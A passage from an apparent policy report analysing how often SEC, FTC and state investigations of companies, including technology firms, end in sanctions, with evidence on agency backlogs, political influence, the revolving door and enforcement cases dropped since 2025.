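| 2021 | 434 | 143 | 120 | 697 |
| 2022 | 463 | 169 | 129 | 761 |
| 2023 | 501 | 162 | 121 | 784 |
| 2024 | 431 | 93 | 59 | 583 |
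| 2025 | 303 | 69 | 84 | 456 |

Follow-on proceedings seek to bar people from the securities business after a conviction or court order, and delinquent-filing cases target companies that have not filed their required reports. Neither type usually needs much new investigation. Excluding both types, closures make up 1,095 of 1,398, or 78%.

The units don't match either. One investigation can produce several actions, such as one against a company and another against its former chief executive. The SEC's release, which appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), does not define a "matter", so the 1,095 matters might include preliminary inquiries that never became investigations. If, hypothetically, there were 400 such inquiries, excluding them would lower the 78% to 70%.

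Timing probably matters more than either of these. The actions and closures recorded in one year come from investigations that began in many years. Suppose an agency opens 1,000 investigations a year and a quarter of them lead to an action. If nothing changes, it will record 250 actions and 750 closures each year, and the annual figures will give the right rate. Then suppose a new director closes 500 old cases that the staff would eventually have closed anyway. That year the agency records 250 actions and 1,250 closures, and the apparent closure rate rises from 75% to 83%, although no company got a different result.

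Fiscal 2025 was an unsettled year for the SEC, whose leadership changed in January 2025. The new leadership says its predecessors rushed to file cases before the presidential inauguration. NYU Stern reports that the agency brought 52 of that year's actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries under the outgoing chair, Gary Gensler, and only four after he left. The new leadership says it moved staff towards fraud cases, which can take two years or more to produce results. It also had a reason to publish the number of closures, since the same release accuses its predecessors of bringing cases to "run up numbers".

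Some enforcement actions never lead to a sanction. Beginning in February 2025, the SEC dismissed seven crypto cases that it had brought under its previous leadership, including one against the exchange Coinbase. Each had counted as an enforcement action in the year the SEC filed it. One large case can also distort the yearly totals for monetary relief. Monetary relief reached a record $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025, but $14.9 billion of that came from a Ponzi scheme case that the SEC filed in 2009. Excluding that case and sums that the SEC treated as satisfied by orders in other proceedings, the total was about $2.7 billion.

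### The fall in new cases since 2025

The SEC has brought even fewer cases since then. Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson (2026), in *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*, estimate from the agency's announcements that it filed 153 actions in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, through June. Full-year totals ranged from 583 to 862 between fiscal 2018 and 2024. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 explains some of the slow start, and September is usually the SEC's busiest month, so the full-year total may be less unusual. But the 60 actions from April to June, well after the shutdown, were still 58% below the average for those months in fiscal 2018 to 2025.

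The drop is steeper for listed companies. The SEC brought five actions against them and their subsidiaries in the first half of fiscal 2026, the fewest in any first half for at least 16 years, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026*. InvestmentNews' *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* (2026) reports that only three of the five named a listed company as a defendant. The total was still a slight increase from three actions in the previous half-year.

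Weak law probably didn't cause such a sudden fall, because the main securities statutes did not change in January 2025. But the fall in actions doesn't show that a smaller share of investigations now ends in sanctions, because the SEC may also have opened fewer investigations. Huffman and colleagues think the number of investigations may instead rise, because the enforcement division has been hiring, and that fewer of them may lead to a case. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how many investigations the SEC opened.

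### Investigations that are still open

The SEC used to publish counts of its pending investigations. Its table for fiscal 2000 lists 1,966 investigations pending at the start of the year, 558 opened, 284 closed and 2,240 pending at the end. Of all the investigations open at some point in the year, 89% were still open at the end. Some of those had probably already led to a sanction, since the SEC keeps a case open until it has accounted for the money, but the rest had no outcome yet.

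Such right-censoring can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose an agency opens 100 investigations in one year. Three years later, it has closed 40 without action and imposed sanctions in 10, and the other 50 are still open. A critic could count the open cases as failures and report a sanction rate of 10%, while the agency could leave them out and report 20%. The final rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. It will probably be above 20% if the agency drops weak cases early and strong ones take longer to finish.

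Statisticians handle this by splitting an investigation's life into years. For each year, they take the cases that were still open at the start and work out what share ended in each way. In this invented example, the number of sanctions in each row is the number of open cases multiplied by the chance of a sanction that year:

| Year of the investigation | Open at the start | Chance of closure without action | Chance of a sanction | Sanctions that year |
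| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 30% | 2% | 2 |
| Second | 68 | 25% | 10% | 6.8 |
| Third | 44.2 | 20% | 25% | 11.1 |

After three years, about 20 of the 100 investigations have ended in a sanction, 56 have closed without action and 24 are still open. An investigation that began 12 months ago can help estimate the first row even if its outcome is not yet known. The method assumes that recent cases will follow the same pattern as older ones, which may be wrong after a change of leadership or when a backlog builds up.

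It also needs three facts about each investigation: when it began, when it ended and how it ended. Blackburne and colleagues had only the dates. Their sample also leaves out investigations still open in August 2017, so it includes only those investigations from 2015 that ended quickly. Solomon and Soltes had all three facts for a group of investigations old enough to have finished. The SEC's 2025 figures don't give any of these facts for individual cases.

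### Counting from the harm

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with harmful incidents and looks at what followed. It covers 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public collection of AI failures and controversies from around the world. The researchers developed a list of possible responses by hand, then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, look for each one in every incident's summary and linked news articles.

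They found an "investigation of harm" in 357 incidents (33.68%), but that category includes investigative journalism and companies' reviews of their own products. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 incidents (20.8%), which is the category closest to this report's definition of an investigation. Fines, bans, prosecutions and other punishments followed 114 incidents (10.75%), and public bodies imposed them in 101 of these. Victims or users received compensation in 65 incidents (6.13%).

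The study does not show what share of official investigations led to a punishment, because Xiao and colleagues counted investigations and punishments separately and did not report how many incidents had both. Dividing the 101 punishments by the 220 investigations gives 46%, but that figure should not be read as the share of investigations that ended in a punishment. Some of the punishments did not involve a company; in one case, police in Massachusetts arrested a man for cyberstalking with AI tools. The language model's labels matched those of human coders for 87% of actions and 79% of the groups responsible, so errors could noticeably distort the rarer categories. The data are also right-censored, because the repository includes recent incidents and few of the lawsuits had finished when the study ended.

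The study is better evidence that American agencies do sometimes impose sanctions over AI. For example, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. But Rite Aid was using AI rather than developing frontier models. The repository also depends on news coverage, so the study provides little evidence about harms that no reporter noticed.

Most misconduct inside companies probably never reaches a reporter or an agency. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) reports more than two substantiated cases per firm per week in the internal records of several large multinational firms. Many of these were presumably matters that no federal agency would pursue, but the chance that a violation leads to a sanction must still be far lower than 25%, the share of fraud investigations that led to an enforcement action.

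Agencies have sometimes destroyed the records that would help fill this gap. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the SEC's policy until July 2010 was to destroy its files on a preliminary inquiry when it closed the inquiry. Researchers may therefore find few records of what the agency looked into and dropped at that stage.

### Why there is no such register for technology companies at the FTC

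No public register shows which technology companies the FTC has investigated and how each investigation ended. The agency seldom announces that it has opened an investigation, and some investigations go inactive without a closing letter, so even a full collection of published letters would not cover every investigation that ended.

The existing databases can't replace a register. The attorneys general's multistate database leaves out investigations that were closed without an announcement. The SEC records include listed technology companies but don't give the subject of each investigation, so nobody can pick out the ones about, say, false claims for an AI product. Blackburne and colleagues' analysis covers only listed companies, and leaving out private ones is a serious gap for studying AI developers. Researchers therefore mostly have to rely on investigations that became public, as do the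 counts of technology cases that agencies have dropped since January 2025.

Anyone who built a register of investigations would have to decide what counts as a technology case and what counts as a single investigation. Amazon sells groceries and cloud computing, so an investigation of its warehouses might or might not count as a technology case. If the FTC and 42 states look into the same conduct, that could be one investigation or 43. These decisions could change the sanction rate a good deal, particularly if the states settle and the FTC does not.

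Confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold totals, though a good one to withhold names. The SEC's table for fiscal 2000 named no companies. The FTC could publish the same four numbers each year, along with how many of the closed investigations had led to an order or a judgment, and reveal very little about any one company. To give a true sanction rate, it would also have to group the outcomes by the year each investigation began.

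## Studies of agency workload and staff incentives

The opening and closing dates in the SEC's records show how many investigations each office had open on a given day. Researchers can use these counts to test the claim that agencies are too busy to pursue good cases. SEC officials have often made this claim, but it needs independent evidence because it helps the agency argue for a larger budget.

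### What busy offices drop

*Wearing out the Watchdog* (Bonsall, Holzman and Miller, 2024) uses records obtained by Blackburne and colleagues to count the open investigations at each SEC office over time, a count it calls the office's backlog. The study then looks at restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, because these ought to attract the SEC's attention however busy an office is. If workload doesn't matter, a company that restates its accounts when the office is overloaded should be as likely to be investigated as one that does so in a quiet year.

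*The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that a rise in backlog of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure varies around its average) cut the relative likelihood of an investigation by 10.4%. An office that would normally investigate 20 of every 100 companies that restated their accounts would therefore investigate about 18. Among the companies that the SEC did investigate, the same rise in backlog cut the likelihood of an enforcement action by 19.4%. If the office normally took action against 5 of those 20 companies, the two effects together would reduce the number to about 3.6, a fall of 28%.

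Investigations by busy offices also took longer. When they ended in an enforcement action, the penalties were smaller and the SEC required fewer changes to how the company was run.

The lower success rate suggests that staff ran short of time during investigations as well as when choosing them. An office that opens fewer cases can be more selective, so its success rate might otherwise have risen.

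Bonsall and colleagues found no evidence that backlog reduced investigations of restatements that involved revenue recognition (the rules on when a company may count a sale as income), or of companies whose top executives had sold a lot of shares while the accounts were wrong. The SEC had publicly named both as priorities. It had also named large losses to investors as a priority, yet busy offices were less likely to investigate the restatements with the largest shareholder losses. Those cases took longer, so they were especially hard for an office that was already behind to take on. In a 2019 version of the paper, they also found that busy offices opened fewer cases involving complex restatements or larger firms.

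This is close to what the constrained-enforcer explanation predicts, and it gives reason to doubt that an overworked agency will take on a large technology company, because investigating a company of that size and complexity is likely to be slow.

Bonsall and colleagues also tested whether busy SEC offices drop only leads that have no merit. They compared companies with serious restatements that the SEC didn't investigate in busy periods with companies that it investigated in quiet ones. The companies that weren't investigated later had somewhat less reliable accounts and lower stock returns, though Bonsall and colleagues describe this evidence as modest. The comparison is some evidence that the SEC lost something by dropping these cases. It doesn't show that they would have ended in sanctions, because an investigation may itself lead a company to improve its accounts.

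Other enforcers don't seem to have made up the difference. The SEC cooperated more with other agencies when it was busy, but total penalties still fell. A busy office was less likely to bring an enforcement action, and shareholders were less likely to file a class action without one, which widened the gap.

### How a queue grows

An office that opens 100 matters a year and spends three years on each will have 300 open at any time. If each takes four years, it will have 400. In general:

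open matters = matters opened per year × years each one takes

If an office has 300 open matters and its staff can finish 100 a year but open 110, it will have 400 open after ten years. A new matter that waits its turn will then take about four years, even though the staff work as hard as before. By then witnesses will have forgotten more, and some of the conduct may be too old to sue over.

Clearing the backlog can be as damaging as letting it grow. If new matters fell back to 100 a year, the office would have to finish 150 a year to return to 300 open matters in two years, with only enough staff to finish 100. The easiest way to make up the difference is to close 50 a year after little further work. Outsiders who saw the closures might suspect political pressure or conclude that the companies were innocent.

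Between 1991 and 2001, the number of cases the SEC's enforcement division opened each year grew by 65%, while its staff grew by only 27%, according to *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011). That is about 30% more new cases per employee.

One of the results on backlog calls for caution, because slow investigations themselves create backlog. An office with unusually difficult cases will have both long investigations and many open ones, so some of the association between the two doesn't show that a heavy workload slowed investigations down.

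### Distance from an SEC office

Geography offers another test of whether cost affects an agency's choices. SEC officials had told government auditors that travel outside their region was a significant expense. The SEC had opened its last new office in 1954, so its office locations were not a response to the accounting scandals Kedia and Rajgopal studied, which came to light between 1997 and 2002.

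If the SEC is short of money, we would expect it to pursue nearby companies more often. It did, but the effect was small. Kedia and Rajgopal estimate that, among companies whose restatements lowered their profits, being within 100 km of an SEC office raised the likelihood of enforcement by only 3.8% relative to the average.

Their better-known result, on deterrence, is their report that counties more than 100 km from an SEC office were three and a half times as likely to have a company restate its profits downwards. The preprint's arithmetic doesn't support a figure that high. They estimate that being close to an office means about 0.1 fewer restating companies per county, then divide this by 0.028, which is the share of all companies that restated (331 out of roughly 11,700). The right comparison is the average number of restating companies per county, which was about 0.34 (331 companies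 across 985 counties), so 0.1 fewer is a reduction of about 30%. That is still a sizeable effect, and fits Becker's idea that companies respond to their chance of getting caught.

However, a company's distance from an SEC office reflects more than travel costs. Kedia and Rajgopal suggest that accountants and lawyers near an office hear more about what its staff are looking for, and that employees near an office are more likely to report misconduct. Even with a larger budget, the SEC might still know less about distant companies than about nearby ones.

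They also found that the SEC took more action when restatements had received more news coverage. They suggested that reporters may have done some of the investigators' work, or that the SEC may have wanted to avoid accusations of ignoring a known scandal. If reporters were supplying good evidence, investigations that began with press attention should succeed more often than others.

### Rewards for opening cases

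SEC investigations that begin because analysts, the media or litigants are scrutinising a company seem less likely to lead to charges. *When are firms on the hot seat?* (Holzman, Marshall and Schmidt, 2024) used SEC records to study what prompts an investigation and whether the prompt predicts charges. Charges were more likely when the company had looked likely to break the rules, for example because it faced new regulations or heavy pressure to beat earnings forecasts. They were also more likely after a public trigger event, such as a restatement, a late filing or the departure of an executive. Both patterns were stronger when the SEC was short of resources.

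Marshall argues in *Who Gets Investigated?* (University of Colorado Boulder) that the SEC's reputation suffers if it ignores a company that others have criticised, so it opens some of these cases to avoid looking negligent, even when the evidence is uncertain. The categories overlap, since Marshall also counts litigation as a trigger event. The low rate of charges also fits the benign explanation that the critics were often wrong.

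The study also found that higher rates of investigation by SEC attorneys went with more promotions and lower staff turnover, while the outcomes of the investigations made little difference. This is a correlation, and it may arise because good lawyers find more to investigate. There are also reasons not to reward outcomes. A lawyer whose promotion depended on charges would be tempted to bring weak ones, and a lawyer who quickly closes a case without merit has done the job well. But if opening an investigation helps a lawyer's career and finishing it does not, lawyers have little career incentive to see a case through its difficult later years.

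These incentives and the backlog effect can together produce many investigations and few results without any corruption. Here is an invented office with both:

| | Normal year | Year after a scandal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases opened on strong signs or trigger events (35% lead to charges) | 60 | 60 |
| Cases opened because of outside scrutiny (10% lead to charges) | 40 | 80 |
| Charges if workload had no effect | 25 | 29 |
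| Charges if the extra work cuts every case's chances by a fifth | 25 | 23 |

After the scandal, the office opens 40% more investigations but brings fewer charges, and the share that leads to charges falls from 25% to about 17%. The staff are diligent and respond to public concern, and nobody outside the agency has asked them to be lenient.

The effect may be stronger in state attorneys general's offices, though this is a guess, because Holzman and colleagues studied only the SEC. SEC staff get little public credit for opening a confidential investigation, but an elected attorney general can announce one the day it begins and get most of the publicity then.

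### Staff and budgets in 2026

The figures below come mainly from the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* and, for California, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026‑27 Budget* (2026). Full-time equivalents count two half-time employees as one.

| Office | Budget | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
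| FTC | $383.6 million for fiscal 2026; $426.7 million requested for 2027 | 1,224 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025; 1,183 requested for 2027 |
| Justice Department's Antitrust Division | $245.0 million for fiscal 2026; $244.8 million requested for 2027 | 776 positions, of which 434 are for attorneys |
| California Department of Justice | $1.3 billion proposed for 2026–27, including $691 million for legal services | 6,093 positions proposed |

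Few of these people work on large technology companies. Under its plan, the FTC has 71 staff for privacy and identity protection and 172 for antitrust enforcement outside mergers, and they cover the whole economy. The agency was suing Amazon, Meta, farm equipment makers, insulin producers and property listing sites at the same time. If each of those five efforts needed 20 people, they would take up 100 of the 172. California's total is even less informative because it includes police work, criminal records and firearms checks.

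Both federal offices are also shrinking. Congress funded 1,100 full-time equivalents at the FTC for fiscal 2026, according to National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). That is 10% below the previous year's actual staffing. The Department of Justice puts the Antitrust Division at 721 for 2026, down from 787. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency needs more money because lawsuits are expensive and it has to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals.

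In May 2026, by contrast, California's justice department asked for $4.1 million to hire 16 temporary antitrust staff, citing reduced federal enforcement (Eichelberger 2026). The plan would increase that number to 34 the following year. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told the Daily Journal that "you can't do it on the cheap", because the companies hire the best lawyers available.

These offices have far less money than the companies they investigate. What a company will spend on a case depends on how much it could lose, so its market value is a poor measure of the gap. The DC Office of Attorney General used that measure when it compared its annual budget of about $150 million with the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, then over $6 trillion. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and refunds to settle with the FTC, 6.5 times the agency's budget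 for the following year. With that much at stake, it could make sense for a company to spend more on a single case than the agency's whole budget. The settlement also shows that an agency with this budget can still win a very large sum.

The Antitrust Division is constrained by its computer systems as well as its budget. It reviewed 343 terabytes of data in fiscal 2025, more than twice as much as two years earlier. According to the Department of Justice, lawyers often wait several weeks before they can read what a company has handed over, and the division's leaders meet regularly to decide whose documents to load next. Some employees spend up to half their time on basic tasks because the systems are outdated. The department makes these complaints in a budget request, where they are to be expected, but the request does not seek an increase in the division's appropriation.

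It asks instead for permission to spend fees that the division has already collected. Companies pay a fee when they notify the government of a large merger, and in fiscal 2025 the division's receipts exceeded its appropriation by $49.2 million, about a fifth of its annual budget. The division could not spend the excess without new legislation, so part of the shortage comes from Congress's decisions about money the government already has.

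### How much more staff would help

Workload probably explains only a small part of the low sanction rate. If reducing the backlog by one standard deviation raised the enforcement rate in Solomon and Soltes's data by 19.4%, from 25% to about 30%, the SEC would still close seven in ten of those fraud investigations without an enforcement action. This rough calculation applies a result about restatements to a somewhat different set of cases and assumes that a smaller backlog raises enforcement as much as a larger one lowers it. But the backlog effect would have to be several times larger to explain most of the closures.

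Even the 19.4% may not be entirely due to workload, because backlogs don't arise at random. A wave of complicated frauds in one region could fill an office with cases that are hard to prove, and a badly managed office could build up a backlog and also lose good cases. Busy offices kept opening the SEC's revenue and insider-selling cases, which is some evidence against simple mismanagement, since that would probably have hurt those cases too. A better test would use a sudden shock, such as a scandal at one company that ties up most of an office, and track the office's unrelated cases.

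Busy agencies may also be fairly good at choosing what to drop. *The road not taken* compares accounting cases in which the SEC imposed sanctions with shareholder class actions that settled without an SEC case. The SEC's cases involved larger and longer-lasting misreporting, even after the researchers controlled for backlogs at the SEC and in the courts. This is consistent with Bonsall and colleagues, because the SEC could generally choose serious cases and still miss some of the worst ones when it was busy.

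It is unclear whether the effect would be larger or smaller for technology companies. When a company restates its accounts, the SEC begins with an admission that they were wrong. An FTC lawyer who suspects a privacy violation may have to work out how the product handles data before knowing whether there is a case, so a staff shortage could do more harm. But an agency's leaders may consider an investigation of Google or OpenAI important enough to staff first, leaving fewer people for lesser-known cases.

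The kind of staff matters too. Bona Law's *Inside State Enforcement* (2026), a newsletter for companies that might face California's antitrust lawyers, reports that the state's antitrust section has almost doubled in size in three years and has hired two economists. It argues that lawyers who can take a case to trial get better settlements because companies take the threat seriously. Bona Law has services to sell, but its opinion fits the logic of bargaining. Hiring people who can only open investigations would do much less. If promotion still depends on opening investigations, an office with 20% more lawyers may open 20% more cases, and each will take as long as before.

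## Studies of lobbying, political control and the revolving door

Workload doesn't explain most of the SEC's closures, so political influence could account for some of them. Officials who grant a favour seldom write it down, so researchers look for indirect signs. They compare companies that donate to politicians, hire lobbyists or employ many voters with similar companies that don't, and check which ones the SEC sanctions. Most of these studies find that the better-connected companies fare better with the SEC. Nearly all of them cover accounting cases, though, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to privacy or competition cases.

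### Donations and lobbying

*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term political connections, built through campaign contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement actions and paid lower penalties when they did. Contributions had more effect when they went to politicians in a strong position to pressure the SEC.

Correia's finding that it matters who gets the money is more persuasive than the average effect. Well-run companies might donate more and also break fewer rules, which would explain the average effect but not why the recipient matters. Companies that expect trouble with the SEC also have the most reason to give to the agency's overseers. But that would tend to hide the effect Correia found, because the companies giving to overseers would be the most likely to be in trouble.

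Lobbying may also delay the discovery of fraud. Yu and Yu (2008), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, studied 205 large frauds discovered between 1998 and 2004. At companies that lobbied, a fraud lasted an average of 711 days before it was discovered, compared with 594 days at other companies. The 117-day gap is statistically weak, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in ten. The gap grew to about 300 days when Yu and Yu controlled for company size, industry and the ratio of market value to book value.

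Regulators were the first to detect 12% of the frauds at lobbying companies and 19% of those at other companies. The paper describes this as a 38% reduction, but it is based on very few cases. Regulators were the first to detect only 34 of the 205 frauds, and roughly a third of the 205 were at lobbying companies. If regulators had detected the same share at lobbying companies as elsewhere, they would have been first to detect about four or five more frauds.

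Companies also spent more on lobbying while a fraud was under way, at $2.08 million a year compared with $1.61 million at other times. This looks like an attempt to buy protection, but lobbying can also prolong a fraud without influencing any investigator. A company that gets the government to keep out a competitor will report better results, and poor results often expose a fraud. Yu and Yu couldn't observe undiscovered frauds, so they may have missed the cases in which lobbying helped most.

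Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), however, found in *Is the SEC captured?* that politically connected companies were more likely to receive comment letters, which SEC staff send when they think a company's filings need improvement. The reviews of these companies also covered more issues and involved more senior staff. Heese et al. consider this inconsistent with capture, and it is hard to reconcile with a general policy of leaving connected companies alone. But a comment letter is much less serious for a company than a sanction, so the SEC could ask connected companies more questions and still punish them less often. If so, influence probably matters most late in the process, when senior officials and commissioners decide whether to bring a case.

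### Companies that employ many voters

A company can have political influence without paying anyone. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2014) tested whether the SEC goes easier on large employers, with data on 93,207 firm-years from 1982 to 2012. Heese matched companies in the top quarter by number of employees with companies that had fewer employees but similar assets, accounting quality, political donations and distance from an SEC office.

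About 0.5% of firm-years at the large employers led to an SEC sanction for false accounts, compared with 1.3% at the matched companies, so the large employers were about 60% less likely to be sanctioned. Heese reports a reduction of about 31%, but that figure compares the large employers with the average for all companies.

The gap was also wider in presidential election years for companies with headquarters in closely contested states that had many Electoral College votes. Companies that employed a large share of the workers in a congressional district faced fewer sanctions if local unemployment was high and the district's representative sat on a committee that oversaw the SEC or set its budget. Greater honesty among large employers is unlikely to explain why the gap depended on elections and committee seats, and their accounts were somewhat less reliable than those of smaller employers.

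Matching can't remove every hidden difference between companies. Heese calculates that the main result could lose statistical significance if an unmeasured factor changed a company's odds of being a large employer by more than about 1.55 times. In *The politics of SEC enforcement or is it data mining?*, Varma objected to how an earlier draft defined labour intensity, as a ratio based on total employees. In the later draft, Heese uses the number of employees instead and finds the same pattern.

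It is debatable whether this is a failure of enforcement. Robert Khuzami, a former director of SEC enforcement, has said that charging a whole company may harm employees who did nothing wrong. A commissioner who agrees might spare a large employer without hearing from Congress. But concern for employees doesn't easily explain why committee seats matter. A frontier AI company with a few thousand employees would presumably get little of this protection, unless politicians believed that many other jobs depended on the company.

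### Meetings with the SEC chair

Companies sometimes take their concerns directly to the head of the agency. For *Why do Companies meet with the SEC Chair?*, Zheng, Naughton and Rogo (2019) used the chairs' official calendars to find meetings with listed companies, and compared them with the confidential dates of SEC investigations. They found 146 firm-years with at least one meeting. Companies with meetings gave an average of $297,928 a year through political action committees (PACs), which raise money for candidates, while other companies gave $35,307. Companies with meetings were also larger, but donations still predicted meetings after controlling for size.

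The odds of a meeting with the SEC were 2.7 times higher when a company was under formal investigation. This suggests companies sought many of the meetings for their own reasons. The figure doesn't show what anyone discussed, and a chief executive whose company is under investigation may also have ordinary business with the SEC.

The paper also reports that a meeting during the investigation was associated with a 22% lower penalty. This figure is wrong because it is the percentage change in the logarithm of the penalty, not the penalty itself. In dollars, the same model predicts a penalty of about $526,000 without a meeting and $28,000 with one, which is about 95% lower. An effect that large is hard to believe. Few companies can have had both a meeting and a penalty, so a handful of unusual cases could explain it.

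Part of the difference may come from where the SEC brought the case. Companies that had met the chair were more likely to go before an administrative law judge than a federal court. Zheng and colleagues argue that defence costs and penalties were much lower in the administrative forum, which could make it better for companies even though the SEC won over 90% of its cases there and only 69% in court. Another possibility is that companies close to settling were more likely both to get a meeting and to have their cases brought in the administrative forum.

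### Do future employers make SEC lawyers softer?

The revolving door is the movement of staff between an agency and the companies it investigates or the law firms that defend them. It could weaken enforcement if agency lawyers went easy on people who might later hire them. It could also strengthen enforcement, because law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) want to hire lawyers who are good at bringing cases, and agency lawyers can show that skill by winning tough ones.

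deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured how aggressive each case was by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied it, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

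Lawyers who left the SEC for firms that often defended clients against it had been tougher while at the agency. An increase in the firm's specialisation in this work, from the middle of the sample to the 75th percentile, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Better lawyers may get both better results and better job offers, which could explain the pattern. But the researchers tried to control for ability, and they found the pattern only for moves to specialist firms.

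There was also some evidence of leniency. On some measures, lawyers based in Washington, who had more access to senior officials, were weaker enforcers, as were those who joined firms that already employed many SEC alumni. Both groups were probably better able to offer employers contacts as well as skill.

The study's main weakness in explaining why investigations end without sanctions is that it covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges, 284 in all. A lawyer who wanted to do a future employer a favour could do more by recommending that the SEC close an investigation, but the lawyers in the sample mostly handled trials, so few of them would have made that recommendation. The study also leaves out the SEC's senior leaders. It is decent evidence against the claim that the revolving door ruins cases once they reach court, but it provides very little evidence about investigations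 that the SEC closes without charges.

Khuzami, who later joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers to defend the revolving door. The watchdog group POGO replied in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that such statistics may miss subtler forms of influence. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on revolving-door staff inconclusive, which still seems right.

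### Technology cases dropped since January 2025

The studies above describe small differences between companies over many years. Federal agencies dropped many technology cases within a few months of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. *Deleting Tech Enforcement* (Claypool, 2025), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, found that at least 104 technology companies faced at least 142 federal investigations and enforcement actions when Trump took office. By August 2025 the administration had withdrawn 38 of these and halted nine, together one in three.

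Each entry in the count is one company facing one agency over one matter, so a single case can appear several times. Microsoft's purchase of Activision appears twice, as does Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, and one inquiry into wages at the data-labelling company Scale AI appears three times. Counting each of these once reduces the 47 to 43. The total of 142 may contain similar duplicates, so the share of one in three may not change much.

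The list describes only 18 of the 47 as investigations. The others include lawsuits, appeals, two pardons and the lifting of economic sanctions on the crypto service Tornado Cash. Some of the companies had already been sanctioned. The crypto exchange BitMEX had pleaded guilty and owed a $100 million fine, which Trump's pardon cancelled. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had to sell parts of its business to complete its merger, which is also a sanction.

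The list also has less to do with the largest technology companies than its title suggests. Crypto companies account for 23 of the 47 entries, and financial technology companies for 11. The SEC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) together account for 27 entries and the FTC for only two, both about the Microsoft–Activision merger. The FTC dropped that case in May 2025, shortly after an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to block the deal.

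Public Citizen also reports that the companies facing enforcement, along with their executives and investors, spent $1.2 billion on political influence during and after the 2024 elections. Nearly half came from Elon Musk and his companies, who spent $352 million, and the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun, who put $194 million into Trump's crypto ventures. The report says Musk accounted for more than half of the $863 million in political spending, but $352 million is about 41%. The total also includes money from major Democratic donors, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and from people tied to companies whose cases were still open.

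The $1.2 billion therefore can't be read as what companies paid to have 47 cases dropped. A better test would be whether companies with ties to Trump had their cases dropped more often than companies without them, but Public Citizen doesn't calculate this. Its list of dropped and halted cases shows no tie to the administration for 17 of the 47 entries, although four of those companies shared a case with a donor. Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, but the FTC still took Meta to trial and got $2.5 billion from Amazon.

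Public Citizen, which lobbies and litigates for consumers, calls the companies lawbreakers throughout its report. But it also says that an investigation doesn't necessarily mean a company broke the law, and that another administration might not have brought a case either. Its count is from August 2025, so some of the halted cases may since have ended or resumed.

### The administration's reasons

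The administration says it is correcting abuses. On his first day in office, Trump signed an order against the "weaponization" of government, which told the attorney general to review enforcement at the Justice Department, the SEC, the FTC and other agencies under President Biden. Many crypto companies had similarly complained that the SEC used lawsuits to impose rules it had never clearly written down. When the SEC dropped its case against the exchange Coinbase, it said it was reforming its approach to the industry and had not based the decision on the merits of the case. A lawyer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, cited the new chair's policy of ending "regulation by enforcement" when postponing a settlement with another exchange, KuCoin.

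Other decisions covered whole areas of law. The CFPB froze all its investigations and cases on February 3, 2025. An executive order that month halted enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribery of foreign officials, and prosecutors then dropped a case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant. The Justice Department also announced new priorities for corporate cases, including in a memorandum of May 12, 2025, according to a law firm's review on Columbia Law School's blog.

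The shift in the SEC's priorities in fiscal 2025 was unusually abrupt for a change of leadership. That year, 52 of the 56 actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries (93%) came before the chair left. In fiscal 2013, when a chair also left early in the year, the share was only 14%, according to NYU Law. The 2013 change took place under the same president, so one would expect a smoother handover. The new leadership also complained that its predecessors had rushed out cases, which, if true, could explain part of the difference.

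### The president's control of the FTC

Presidents have long been able to dismiss the officials who run the Justice Department, but when Congress created the FTC in 1914, it let the president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming any of these grounds. The stated reason was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

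Slaughter sued and won in a lower court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about President Franklin Roosevelt's attempt to remove an FTC commissioner. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned that precedent 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and held that the firing was lawful, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the decision, which allows the president to remove commissioners over policy, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2026).

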